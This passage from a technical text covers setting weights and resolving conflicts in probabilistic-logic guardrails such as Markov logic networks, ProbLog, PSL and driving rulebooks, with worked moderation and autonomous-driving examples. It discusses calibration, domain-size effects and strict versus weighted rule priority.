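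The builder can use the same labels to check calibration, particularly for scores near the cut-off, where small errors change decisions. The builder should repeat this check for each important group of inputs. The builder should also compare how often two detectors fail together with the product of their separate failure rates, which is the rate expected if they failed independently.

Before training, it is worth counting the meanings that the rules allow, by hand for a small set or with countrss for a larger one. After training, changing a rule and retesting the decisions, as in the ambulance case, can expose a shortcut that ordinary tests miss. The builder also has to decide how to handle unfamiliar inputs. If pedestrian were treated as false whenever the detector couldn't interpret the image, the car could drive on, so the rules need to make it slow down or stop when the answer is unknown.

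## Setting the weights

The weight of 2 on the moderation rule was arbitrary. In a real system, the designer can ask an expert for the weight or fit it to records of past behaviour, labelled decisions, or labels that a program generates from the rules.

### Asking an expert

An expert can estimate how often a rule holds, and the designer can convert the estimate to log odds. A rule that holds 99 times in 100 gets a weight of ln 99, or 4.6. This conversion is exact only if the rule shares no predicates with other rules. It also requires precise estimates of rare exceptions, where human judgement is probably weakest. Few people can tell one exception in a hundred from one in a thousand, but the second rate gives a weight of 6.9 and makes a violation ten times less likely. However, an expert can estimate the probability of something that has never happened, which is impossible from records alone.

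### Fitting weights to records

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the recorded world x as probable as possible. In Markov logic, the logarithm of that probability is

$$\ln P(x)=\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x)-\ln Z,\qquad Z=\sum_{x'}\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\,n_i(x')\Big)$$

where x′ runs over all possible worlds. The derivative of the first term with respect to w_i is n_i(x), the number of ground versions of rule i that hold in the records. Differentiating ln Z gives the same count averaged over all worlds, with each world weighted by its probability:

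$$\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial w_i}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x'}n_i(x')\exp\Big(\sum_k w_k\,n_k(x')\Big)=\mathbb{E}[n_i]$$

The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(x)}{\partial w_i}=n_i(x)-\mathbb{E}[n_i]$$

or the observed count of satisfied ground rules minus the expected count. If the records satisfy a rule more often than the model expects, its weight goes up. The function is concave, so there are no false peaks, as *Weight Learning in a Probabilistic Extension of Answer Set Programs* (2018) notes for a closely related language.

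In a set of 1,000 independent objects, seven are recorded as in violation, so the rule "x is not in violation" has an observed count of 993. At weight 0, the model's expected count is 500 and the gradient is the difference, 493. At weight 3, the expected count is 952.6 and the gradient is 40.4. The expected and observed counts are equal when the weight is ln(993/7), or about 4.95.

The expected count was easy to calculate here because the objects are independent. When rules link them, the expectation is a sum over every possible world, and it changes whenever a weight changes. Each training step therefore has to run marginal inference again. This is also true when neural networks replace the written rules, as in *Parallel Noising in Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2026).

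*Markov Logic Networks in the Analysis of Genetic Data* (2010) avoids computing Z by predicting each ground predicate from its Markov blanket, the set of predicates that share a ground rule with it. *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (2020) does the same but fills in unobserved neighbours with a neural network's predictions. In both, the neighbours' values come mostly from the records during training, but a deployed system may have to infer them all at once.

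*Probabilistic Similarity Logic* (2012), an early paper on PSL, replaces the expected value with the value in the single most probable world. This can make the learned weight very inaccurate. With the 1,000 objects above, the most probable world has no violations at any positive weight, so the approximate gradient is always 993 − 1,000 = −7. Training then pushes the weight towards zero instead of 4.95. The approximation is more sensible when objects have different evidence, because changing a weight then changes the most probable world.

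If every rule has at most two variables, exact training takes time polynomial in the number of objects, as *Lifted Weight Learning of Markov Logic Networks Revisited* (2019) explains. *Domain-Liftability of Relational Marginal Polytopes* (2020) extends the result to every MLN for which computing Z takes polynomial time. These methods are fast because they treat objects as interchangeable, so they lose much of their speed when a classifier gives each object its own score.

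### Fitting weights to labels

A moderation system only has to predict the right labels for the messages it receives. Discriminative training therefore maximises the probability of the labels given the inputs, without modelling which messages people send. The gradient is still observed minus expected, but the expectation covers only worlds that agree with the inputs, of which there are four for m1.

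With a weight of 2, the probability that m1 satisfies the moderation rule is 0.94. If reviewers label m1 as containing instructions and unsafe, the observed count is 1 and the gradient is 0.06. If they label it as containing instructions but safe, perhaps because it quotes a news report, the count is 0 and the gradient is −0.94. At this weight, one exception cancels about sixteen confirmations. ShieldAgent's training loss also uses labels, but an example whose score already has the correct sign adds nothing to it.

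Human labels are expensive, and rare cases may have none. A program can generate inputs, label them using the written rules, and train the weights to reproduce those labels, as Kang and Li do for R²-Guard. This produces as many rare cases as the designer wants, but it can't reveal a bad rule, because the rules produced the labels. If every simulated label obeys a rule, the likelihood keeps rising as that rule's weight grows, so the final weight depends on when training stopped or how strongly large weights were penalised.

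### Why frequency isn't importance

Suppose a company fits weights to a year of staff activity. Employees put the date in a file name correctly 99.9% of the time, but 30% of them share passwords. If the rules are independent, the file-name rule gets a weight of 6.9 and the password rule gets 0.85. In the fitted model, a misplaced date is far stronger evidence that something is wrong than a shared password is.

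The weights correctly describe how the company's staff behave. Maximum likelihood estimates how often people follow a rule, and its gradient has no term for harm. A guardrail that used these weights as penalties would reproduce the staff's bad habits and block harmless typing errors.

Labels help if they record what should have happened. Reviewers can mark every shared password as a violation, however common sharing is. But the fitted weight still measures how well the rule predicts the reviewers' labels. Two rules that predict them equally well get similar weights, even if breaking one wastes a few minutes and breaking the other destroys a database. The designer can multiply each example's contribution to the gradient by the severity of the harm involved, but the model's outputs are then no longer ordinary probabilities. Also lowering the cut-off to account for the same harm would count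 it twice.

Catastrophic violations are the hardest case because the records may contain none. If all 1,000 objects obey the rule, the expected count is below the observed count at every finite weight, so the gradient never reaches zero and no finite weight is best. Training software usually prevents this by regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of w²/2, the fitted weight is 5.2, which implies one violation in about 190 cases. With a penalty one-hundredth as large, the fitted weight is 9.3, which implies one in about 10,700. The estimated risk is 56 times smaller solely because of the penalty, since the records are the same.

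Adding examples of the catastrophe can make this worse. If the designer adds 100 invented violations to the 1,000 clean records and fits by maximum likelihood, the weight falls to ln 10, or 2.3, because violations are now common in the training data. To avoid this, the designer has to label the invented cases as unsafe and use discriminative training.

### More objects, more violations

A weight that works in a small test can fail in a larger deployment. Take the rule "x is not in violation" again, with weight 5 and independent objects. Each object has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.0067, of being in violation. The probability that none of n objects is in violation is

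$$\Big(\frac{e^5}{1+e^5}\Big)^n\approx 0.9933^{\,n}$$

| Objects | Probability of no violation | Expected violations | Weight needed for a 99% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 6.7 | 11.5 |

The violation rate per object stays the same as the number of objects grows, so a weight of 5 still works if the designer wants that rate below 1%. If the designer wants no violations at all, the weight has to rise by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in the number of objects.

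### When objects are linked

The effect of the number of objects is harder to predict when the objects are linked. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, studied how an MLN behaves as the number of objects grows without limit. In one result, contact between agents is mutual and the only rule, a soft one, is that no agent is in contact with more than Δ others, where Δ is a fixed positive integer. For a fixed number of agents, raising the weight brings the probability that every agent complies arbitrarily close to 1. But for any fixed weight, however large, that probability tends to 0 as the number of agents grows.

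To see why, suppose we take any network that obeys the rule and connect one agent to Δ + 2 others. The number of ground rules this breaks has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n, so the new network is less probable by at most a fixed factor. But we can pick any of the n agents, and each choice leads to different networks. As n grows, the networks in which one agent breaks the rule eventually become more probable, in total, than all the networks that obey it.

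The theorem doesn't show how soon this happens. The bound in Koponen's proof is a constant divided by n. For Δ = 1 and weight 1 the constant is 2⁷³⁶, so the bound guarantees nothing for any network that could exist. (Koponen uses powers of 2 instead of e, which doesn't affect the limit.) The actual decline could start at a far smaller n, and a designer has to run simulations to find out. Koponen also proves that for large n the model almost certainly breaks at most n²/w of the n^(Δ+2) ground rules, a share that approaches zero as n grows. A large network can therefore satisfy a soft rule in almost every case and still almost always contain at least one violation.

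In another of Koponen's examples, a rule adds weight 1 for every ordered pair of objects, including an object paired with itself, if both have a given property or both lack it. With only five objects, the rule raises the chance that they are all alike in this respect from 6% to 98%.

A designer might write such a rule to make related messages share a label. Suppose it links a thousand messages, one with an unsafe score of 0.9 and the rest with 0.5. The model then gives a probability of about 0.9 that all thousand are unsafe. If the other 999 score 0.48 instead, their small differences from 0.5 add up, and the model labels every message safe, including the one that scored 0.9. Fitting the weight to pairs of messages would not reveal this problem.

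Small errors in the weights can matter too. *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (Tousinejad and Koponen, 2026) analyses MLNs with one property, one relation and rules about pairs of objects. In some of these MLNs, the probability of every first-order statement tends to 0 or 1 as the number of objects grows. In others, the probabilities of some statements tend to one half, and in a third group, some probabilities never settle. Changing the weights by an arbitrarily small amount can move an MLN from any of these behaviours to another.

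In other cases the size of the weight doesn't matter. If a soft rule discourages any three agents from all being in contact, a large network almost certainly splits into two groups of similar size, with hardly any contact inside either. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026) prove in *Exponential random graph models with soft clique constraints* that this happens at every positive weight. A designer who picked a tiny weight to express a mild preference would therefore get the same large-scale structure as with a huge weight.

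These results concern particular rules, and some MLNs behave well. Koponen shows that when the language has just one predicate, and it describes single objects, the weights do determine which proportions of objects can have the property in a large domain. But no general theory exists for predicting whether a learned weight will carry over to a larger domain.

### Rescaling the weights

An obvious fix is to make the weight depend on the number of objects. In *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) divide each rule's weight by a scaling factor. For each predicate in a rule, they count how many ground versions of the rule a single ground version of the predicate can appear in, and they use the largest count as the factor. In the rule about pairs of messages, each message appears alongside n others, so the factor is n. Each message then depends on the average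 of the others instead of their total, which removes the runaway agreement.

A rule with one variable has a factor of 1, so the method leaves the weight-5 example unchanged. The chance of no violation among 1,000 objects is still 0.001.

A more serious problem arises when the predicates in a rule have different numbers of connections. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic* (Weitkämper, 2021) examines rules of the form P ⇒ R(x), where P is a single fact and R(x) is a property of each object. A safety rule of this form might require agent x to stop if the system is in emergency mode. The table shows the effect of giving the rule a weight of 5 when there is no other evidence.

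| Agents | Emergency mode, ordinary MLN | Emergency mode, rescaled | Agent stops in an emergency, ordinary MLN | Agent stops in an emergency, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.993 | 0.501 |

In the ordinary MLN, each additional agent makes emergency mode less probable, for the same reason that the moderation rule lowered the probability that m1 contained instructions. With ten agents, the probability of an emergency is close to zero before any evidence is added. Rescaling mostly fixes that, but it divides the weight by the number of agents, so in an emergency with a thousand agents, each one is about as likely to keep going as to stop. Weitkämper proves that the overall probability of R(x) tends to one half in both versions, whatever the weight. Averaging the connection counts instead of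 taking their maximum doesn't solve the problem, because no single scaling factor suits both predicates. A designer can avoid this problem here by treating emergency mode as an observed fact and leaving the weight unscaled.

Weitkämper's own repair uses a directed model, relational logistic regression, where some predicates are causes and others are effects. The probability of an effect Q is

$$P(Q)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\sum_i w_i s_i\big)}$$

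where s_i is the share of cases in which condition i holds. Because each weight acts on only one effect, there is no need to compromise between predicates. Weitkämper gives an algorithm that computes the limiting probabilities from the weights and proves that it is correct. The method suits a model that learns from a random sample of a larger population, since shares in a sample resemble those in the whole.

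It has two drawbacks. The causes and effects can't form a loop, so it can't directly describe agents that influence one another. Shares are also unsuitable for some dangers. Suppose a building's evacuation rule has a baseline of −4 and a weight of 8 on the share of smoke detectors that are sounding. If one detector sounds, the probability of evacuation is 0.98 when it is the only detector in the building, but 0.02 when there are a hundred. Weitkämper accepts that some questions depend on counts and should keep their original weights, and argues that the designer has to decide between shares and counts from what the rule means.

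Koponen objects more broadly that no known rescaling formula keeps the weights relevant in every case, and that it is unclear what would make one formula the right one. Tousinejad and Koponen add that in the MLNs they studied, dividing every weight by n makes the limiting probability of each first-order statement independent of the rules and weights.

Chen et al. (2024), in *Understanding Domain-Size Generalization in Markov Logic Networks*, take a more modest approach and keep the variance of the weights low during training, for instance by regularisation. This improved generalisation across domain sizes on four datasets. But regularisation also sets the weight of a rule that nobody has yet broken, so a penalty that helps the everyday rules may leave a rule against catastrophe too weak.

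### Testing the weights

A designer should start by varying each weight and recording which decisions change. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system blocks m1 at any rule weight above 0.14, so it matters little whether the true value is 1 or 3. If changing a weight by 1 reverses many decisions, the designer needs better evidence for that weight. The designer should also vary the weights of correlated rules together, because one weight can hide an error in another.

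The next test varies the number of objects, from the number in the training data to the most the designer expects in deployment. At each size, the designer should repeat the changes to the weights, since a change that is harmless with ten agents may matter with a thousand, and record the violation rate per object, the probability of no violation anywhere, and the probability that each rule's condition holds. The condition probabilities would reveal the vanishing emergency mode. A count of violations would miss it, because the emergency rule can't be broken if the system never infers an emergency.

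The designer should build a separate test set of rare violations and keep it out of training. If 10,000 ordinary cases include seven catastrophic ones, a system can miss all seven and still be 99.93% accurate, so the designer should report results for each catastrophic rule separately. The system must catch every violation in roughly 3,000 test cases to show, with about 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Some cases should break only the catastrophic rule while satisfying several everyday rules that favour the action, because the combined weight of the everyday rules can exceed that of the catastrophic rule. If no weight passes this test at every size without blocking too many safe actions, the designer should remove the rule from the weighted sum and make it a hard constraint.

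## Resolving conflicts between rules

Making a rule hard protects it from the weights of other rules, but not from another hard rule that contradicts it. Suppose one rule makes a car brake whenever there is a pedestrian ahead, and another forbids braking when an ambulance is close behind:

pedestrian ⇒ brake

ambulance ⇒ ¬brake

When both are present, the car can't obey both rules, so somebody has to rewrite one. Other conflicts need a different repair. A rule may lack an exception, the system may not know which of two rules applies, or both rules may be right and one has to take priority. Weights help mainly when both rules are right, and even then they can produce decisions the designer never intended.

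### Contradictory hard rules

If the pedestrian and the ambulance are both known facts, an MLN with these two hard rules permits no world. The constant Z is then zero, so the formula for a world's probability divides zero by zero and the distribution is undefined. Software that approximates a hard rule with a very large weight hides the problem. If the two weights are equal, it gives braking a probability of 0.5 without reporting a contradiction.

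A conflict between rules is even harder to notice when the facts are uncertain. Suppose two independent detectors report a pedestrian and an ambulance, each with probability 0.9, and there is no other evidence about braking. The most likely case, with probability 0.81, is that both are present, but the hard rules exclude it. After normalisation, the probability of a pedestrian falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

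A ProbLog rule can't have "not brake" as its conclusion, so the designer needs a second predicate, such as keep_moving. The program can then derive both brake and keep_moving, because nothing in it makes them exclusive. The designer can exclude this by adding evidence that the two are never true together. If both detections are certain, this evidence has probability zero, and every probability conditioned on it is undefined. If each detection has probability 0.9, the evidence lowers the probability of a pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.47.

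In PSL, the hard rules require the truth value of brake to be at least that of pedestrian and at most one minus that of ambulance. If pedestrian and ambulance are both 1, no value of brake satisfies both rules. If they are both 0.5, a brake value of 0.5 does, so the contradiction does not appear until the detectors become more confident. If the rules are soft, with equal weights and squared penalties, the result is 0.5 even when both facts are certain. With linear penalties, every value from 0 to 1 is equally good, and the answer depends on the solver. Braking halfway may be the worst choice, since the car could hit the pedestrian and still block the ambulance.

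*Weighted Rules under the Stable Model Semantics* (Lee and Wang, 2016) introduces LPMLN, a language that can draw conclusions from contradictory hard rules. It attaches Markov logic weights to answer set programs, which are logic programs whose possible worlds are stable models. Roughly, a stable model is a world that obeys the rules and in which the rules support everything that is true. To weigh a world, LPMLN collects the rules that hold in it and checks whether the world is a stable model of those rules alone. If so, the world's weight is the exponential of the rules' total weight, as in an MLN; otherwise, it is zero. Hard rules have a weight α, which grows without limit.

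Lee and Wang's example has three hard rules: resident birds are birds, migratory birds are birds, and nothing is both resident and migratory. One database lists Jo as resident and another lists Jo as migratory. If the two entries are also hard, the five statements can't all hold. Three worlds break just one of them, and each gets a probability of 1/3. Jo is a bird in all three, so that conclusion is certain. If the entries are soft instead, with a weight of 2 for resident and 1 for migratory, the probabilities are 0.67 that Jo is only resident, 0.24 that Jo is only migratory and 0.09 that Jo is neither. The probability that Jo is a bird then drops to 0.91.

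Lee and Wang also define a stricter version that counts only worlds obeying every hard rule. It is undefined for the original five statements. That is inconvenient for merging databases but probably better for a safety system, which can detect an undefined answer and switch to a fallback, whereas the other version breaks a hard rule without warning. Designers can find many contradictions before deployment by using a logic solver to check that every plausible combination of facts leaves at least one permitted action.

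### A general rule with an exception

A rule that classifies messages with self-harm instructions as unsafe may also apply to training material for crisis counsellors. If the designer adds a second rule that training material is not unsafe, the two rules contradict each other for any message that fits both.

In an MLN, the designer can make both rules soft and give the exception more weight. If the general rule has weight 2 and the exception has weight 5, a message that meets both conditions has log odds of 2 − 5 = −3 of being unsafe, or a probability of 0.05. But the exception has to outweigh all the applicable general rules combined. If three rules of weight 2 mark the same message as unsafe, the probability rises to 0.73. A safer approach is to write the exception into the general rule's condition, as "instructions and not training ⇒ unsafe". But an MLN can then satisfy the rule partly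 by making the exception more probable. With scores of 0.6 for instructions, 0.48 for unsafe and 0.05 for training material, a hard rule of this form raises the probability of training material to 0.07.

ProbLog has a natural way to write exceptions:

`unsafe(M) :- instructions(M), \+ training(M).`

The symbol `\+` means "cannot be derived". If the system can't derive that a message is training material, the exception doesn't apply, which is usually the safe default. With the same scores, P(unsafe) is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The exception affects only the rule that contains it, so another rule can still make the message unsafe for a different reason. LPMLN treats missing support the same way and also allows weights. Lee and Wang show that LPMLN includes ProbLog as a special case.

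PSL uses Łukasiewicz logic, so it calculates the truth value of "instructions and not training" by subtracting the value of training from that of instructions, with a minimum of zero. If both values are 0.6, the result is zero and the rule requires nothing. But if those values were independent probabilities, there would be a 24% chance that the message contained instructions and wasn't training material.

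### Uncertainty about which rule applies

Suppose a service must block gambling content for minors and must not block it for adults, and an age estimator gives a probability of 0.3 that a user is a minor. These rules don't conflict, because only one of them applies to each user. The uncertainty is about whether this user is a minor.

ProbLog gives a probability of 0.3 that the service should block the content, and the service can then decide using a cut-off based on the harm of each mistake. PSL gives blocking a truth value of 0.3, which satisfies both rules with no penalty. The zero penalty makes the conflict seem resolved, but the service must still either block the content or show it.

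In Markov logic, giving the rule for minors more weight can lower the estimated probability that the user is a minor, and this error is easy to miss. If both rules have the same weight and there is no other evidence, the probability stays at 0.30. If a designer who cares more about minors gives the rule for minors a weight of 5 and the adult rule a weight of 1, the probability falls to 0.24. As with the moderation rule, extra weight favours worlds where the rule's condition is false. The designer should first estimate the user's age without these rules, then account for the harm to minors when setting the cut-off.

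### When several small rules outweigh a large one

The remaining conflicts occur even though every rule is right and every fact is known. For example, a car behind a broken-down vehicle should stay in its lane and make progress, but it can't do both. An MLN favours the action whose satisfied rules have the larger total weight. PSL with linear penalties behaves similarly, while squared penalties favour a compromise, such as straddling the lane boundary. ProbLog's probabilities describe how likely something is to be true, not how preferable it is, so the designer has to add utilities with DTProbLog.

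In all these sums, gains on some rules can compensate for breaking another. Suppose a safety rule has weight 10, each convenience rule has weight 1.5, and breaking the safety rule lets the system satisfy several convenience rules that it would otherwise break. If an MLN has only two possible worlds, one that breaks the safety rule and one that breaks those convenience rules, their probabilities are as follows.

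| Convenience rules gained | Their total weight | Probability of breaking the safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 10.5 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.88 |

If someone adds two convenience rules to a list of six, the system breaks the safety rule, even though the safety rule itself hasn't changed.

Engineers know about this problem and sometimes accept it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving controller with four tiers of rules: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. The tiers' weights differ by orders of magnitude, but the researchers state that a large enough benefit in a lower tier can outweigh a safety violation. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint, and only physical limits such as maximum steering are hard. The researchers chose weights because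 enforcing the tiers one after another takes several optimisations per decision. In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the controller's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human driving. Compliance with speed limits was 2.3 points lower, mostly in the hardest scenarios.

### Weights that reproduce strict priority

Strict priority, also called lexicographic priority, works like alphabetical order. The system compares two options on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. For true-or-false rules, weights reproduce this order under MAP inference if each ground rule outweighs everything below it combined:

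$$w_i>\sum_{j\ \text{below}\ i}n_j\,w_j$$

Here n_j is the number of ground versions of rule j. If two worlds tie on everything above level i and one breaks fewer ground rules at level i, that world gains at least w_i at that level and can lose at most the sum on the right. In the compensation example, the safety rule needs a weight above 12.

A fixed safety weight stops meeting this condition as the number of ground rules grows. For example, a convenience rule about pairs of objects might have a weight of 0.001. With 100 objects, it has 10,000 ground versions, one for each ordered pair, including each object paired with itself. Their total weight is 10, the same as the safety rule's. With 1,000 objects, the total is 1,000. The designer therefore has to recompute the safety weight whenever the number of objects changes.

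The condition also does not cover marginal inference. If the safety rule has a weight of 12.1 and the weights of the convenience rules total 12, MAP inference always selects a world that satisfies the safety rule, but the world that violates it still has a probability of 0.475. If several worlds violate the rule, their combined probability can exceed one half.

Rules that can be violated by degrees are harder to rank by weight. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) compare an option that violates the more important rule by 3.005 and the other rule by 100 with an option that violates them by 3.006 and 2. Under strict priority, the first option ranks higher because it violates the more important rule by 0.001 less. A weighted sum gives the same ranking only if that rule's weight is more than 98,000 times the other's,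 and a smaller difference on that rule would require a larger ratio. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) point out that in general no finite threshold for this ratio works for every pair of decisions.

Halder and colleagues solve this by rounding violations to a limited number of levels. In their overtaking example, collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress has 0 to 6, and leaving the lane has 0 to 3. They give these rules weights of 32, 4 and 1. The other two rules can add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so they can never outweigh a collision. A route that avoids a collision and has level 1 on both other rules scores 5, while a route that stays in its lane but collides and has level 4 on lack of progress scores 48.

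As a side effect, rounding makes two routes in the same interval count as equal, so a lower-priority rule can reverse their order. Collision also has only two levels in this scheme, so a gentle collision ranks no better than a severe one when the planner can't avoid both.

A planner needs only the best option, not a ranking of every pair. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a weighted sum to find that option. The theory covers convex problems with hinge penalties, the type PSL solves. Suitable finite weights often exist when the penalties are linear, but with squared penalties no finite weight is enough if obeying the rule requires any sacrifice on other objectives.

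In the first PSL example, linear penalties raised the value of unsafe from 0.48 to the required 0.6 at any rule weight above 1. With squared penalties, the value falls short by 0.12/(1 + w), where w is the rule weight. This shortfall is about 0.006 at weight 20 but never zero.

In practice, suitable weights soon stop working. Hajieghrary and colleagues computed them for recorded driving scenes of 14 types, and no single set worked for all the sampled moments in any type. When they sampled one drive every tenth of a second, the typical set had stopped working by the next sample. The usual practice of separating tiers by large ratios, such as 100:10:1, was also a poor guide. In nine of the eleven types where they could calculate good weights, the three tiers needed weights within roughly a factor of two of each other. Each tier also has to outweigh the car's ordinary driving objective. In two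 types of scene, comfort needed a weight of at least 89, but the usual weights gave it 10.

### When weak signs add up

A system can also reach a verdict that no single rule supports. Suppose a message might be unsafe for eight independent reasons, each with a probability of 0.1. ProbLog combines them as

$$1-(1-0.1)^8=0.57$$

With a cut-off of 0.5, the system blocks the message although no single reason is likely to apply.

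If the reasons are independent, 0.57 is correct, and the message is more likely to be unsafe than not. But if all eight scores come from one classifier reacting to one alarming word, the reasons may be all true or all false, in which case the probability is only 0.1. If no two of the reasons can be true at once, the probability is 0.8.

The alternative is to use only the strongest rule, which gives 0.1 and lets the message through. This protects against accidentally duplicated rules. In ProbLog, two copies of a rule with probability 0.3 give 0.51 and push the message over the cut-off, while the strongest-rule method still gives 0.3. But it misses cases like the earlier message with two independent scores of 0.4, which was more likely than not to be unsafe. Taking the strongest rule makes most sense for limits that must all hold, as when a vehicle follows the most restrictive of several speed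 limits.

When several rules support the same conclusion, probabilistic soft logic (PSL) uses the strongest one by default. If eight reasons each have a truth value of 0.1, the eight rules of the form "reason ⇒ unsafe" are all satisfied once unsafe reaches 0.1, and adding more rules like them can't push it higher. The designer can instead require unsafe to be at least the sum of the eight values, which is 0.8. A Markov logic network (MLN) adds log odds. If a message's log odds of being unsafe start at −3, a probability of about 5%, and each of eight observed warning signs adds 0.4, one sign raises the probability to 7% and all eight raise it to 55%.

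A reasonable compromise is to group the rules by the source of their evidence, take the strongest rule in each group and combine only those. If the eight rules draw on two independent classifiers, and the strongest rule in each group has a strength of 0.1, the combined strength is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

### Enforcing priorities without choosing weights

Weighted MaxSAT is the optimisation problem behind MAP inference in Markov logic. Each clause has a positive weight and consists of statements or negated statements joined by "or". A solver looks for the assignment of true and false that maximises the total weight of the satisfied clauses. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) explains that in the partial version, some clauses are hard, meaning they have no weight and must be satisfied. Among the weighted clauses, eight of weight 1.5 still outweigh one of weight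 10, so satisfying many minor rules can compensate for breaking an important one.

*On Solving Boolean Multilevel Optimization Problems* (2009) describes two ways to add priority levels. The first gives each lower-level clause a weight of 1 and each upper-level clause a weight one greater than the number of lower-level clauses. The second solves the levels in order of priority. In the compensation example, the solver would first find that it can satisfy the safety clause, make that result a hard constraint, and then satisfy as many convenience clauses as possible. *Solving Linux Upgradeability Problems Using Boolean Optimization* (2010) uses the second method to choose software packages and notes that the solver then no longer has to manipulate weights. A moderation system follows the same logic if it checks its safety categories before anything else.

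Minimum-violation planning applies priorities to a whole course of action. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) considers a car that has to reach its destination while staying in the right lane and avoiding obstacles. If the car can't obey every rule, the planner looks for a route that keeps the most important rules and temporarily breaks less important ones. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) measures how badly a route breaks the rules by turning the rules into a weighted automaton, a set of states with weights on the transitions between them. The automaton processes the route step by step and adds up the weights of the violations.

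Rulebooks go further and allow the designer to leave some priorities open. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed them for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. A rule is a function r that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

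$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y)$$

where r′ > r means that r′ has higher priority. In other words, wherever x does worse, it has to do better on something more important. Every outcome is allowed in principle, so a rulebook can't become undefined as an MLN can. If all the options are terrible, it still ranks them, although it may leave some pairs unranked.

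Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car approaching an obstacle. It has four possible routes, listed from shortest to longest.

| Route | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | no | no | yes |
| D | no | no | yes |

Avoiding blockage has the highest priority and keeping the route short has the lowest. If the designer doesn't rank clearance against lane keeping, route A is worse than all the others and C beats D because it is shorter, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether B or C is better. Ranking lane keeping above clearance selects B, and the reverse order selects C. When the researchers tried both orders in their planner, the car's route changed accordingly.

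The other experiment shows how much the order of the rules can matter. The planner's car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for it to brake in time. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down before the impact. If the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving the wrong way. The rulebook makes it easy to see that this second ranking accepts a faster impact to avoid fault, but it doesn't show that the choice is right.

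### Strict priority or trade-offs

The best argument for strict priority is that higher-ranked rules keep their precedence as the rule set grows. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses an existing strict preference. With weights, every new convenience rule can change decisions about safety. This matters for systems such as ShieldAgent, where a language model extracts the rules and nobody may notice how many of them favour the same action.

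The best argument for trade-offs comes from uncertainty. Two routes almost never have exactly the same probability of a collision, so under strict priority the lower rules hardly ever matter. If one route has a probability of 0.00100 and the other 0.00101, the system chooses the first even if it takes an hour longer. Designers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, as Halder and colleagues do, but they then have to decide how much extra risk is negligible, which is itself a trade-off between safety and everything else.

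Optimising one rule at a time can also miss better solutions. Passing an obstacle on the left or the right may be equally safe, but a solver that optimises only for safety may choose the left and never find the route on the right that also stays in lane. Penlington and colleagues start with weights that let every rule influence the search, then gradually shrink those of the less important rules. Their method outperformed one-at-a-time optimisation in a driving case study. Halder and colleagues also compared their combined score with one-at-a-time optimisation on 1,750 simulated driving scenarios. The one-at-a-time method found no feasible solution in 51.3% of them, and where it did find one, the two methods' solutions were nearly identical in quality. Both experiments compare ways of achieving the strict order, but do not test whether it is better than a trade-off.

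Hajieghrary and colleagues ran a strict planner and a planner with weights of 1000, 100 and 10 in 16 simulated scenarios, and compared both with an older planner that puts all the rules in one tier. By the priority order, the strict planner beat the older one in 12 scenarios and the weighted planner did so in 11. The strict and weighted planners differed more on one serious violation, overlap between the car's outline and another vehicle's. This occurred in two scenarios with the strict planner, usually to a very small extent, and in eight with the weighted one. In exchange, the strict planner's comfort violations were typically about seven times those of the older planner. The weighted planner took about a sixth of the strict planner's computing time. Because the scoring uses strict priority, the result can't show whether the loss of comfort was worthwhile.

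In a separate test on 11 scenarios, the researchers combined the two methods in a planner that used calibrated weights and switched to strict optimisation when the pattern of satisfied tiers changed, which happened in about 35% of steps. Even when judged by the strict priority order, the combined planner beat the fully strict one in nine scenarios, tied in one and lost in one. The researchers call this result exploratory because it narrowly misses significance after correction for multiple comparisons. A plausible explanation is that the strict planner makes the best choice at each instant without accounting for its effect on the rest of the drive.

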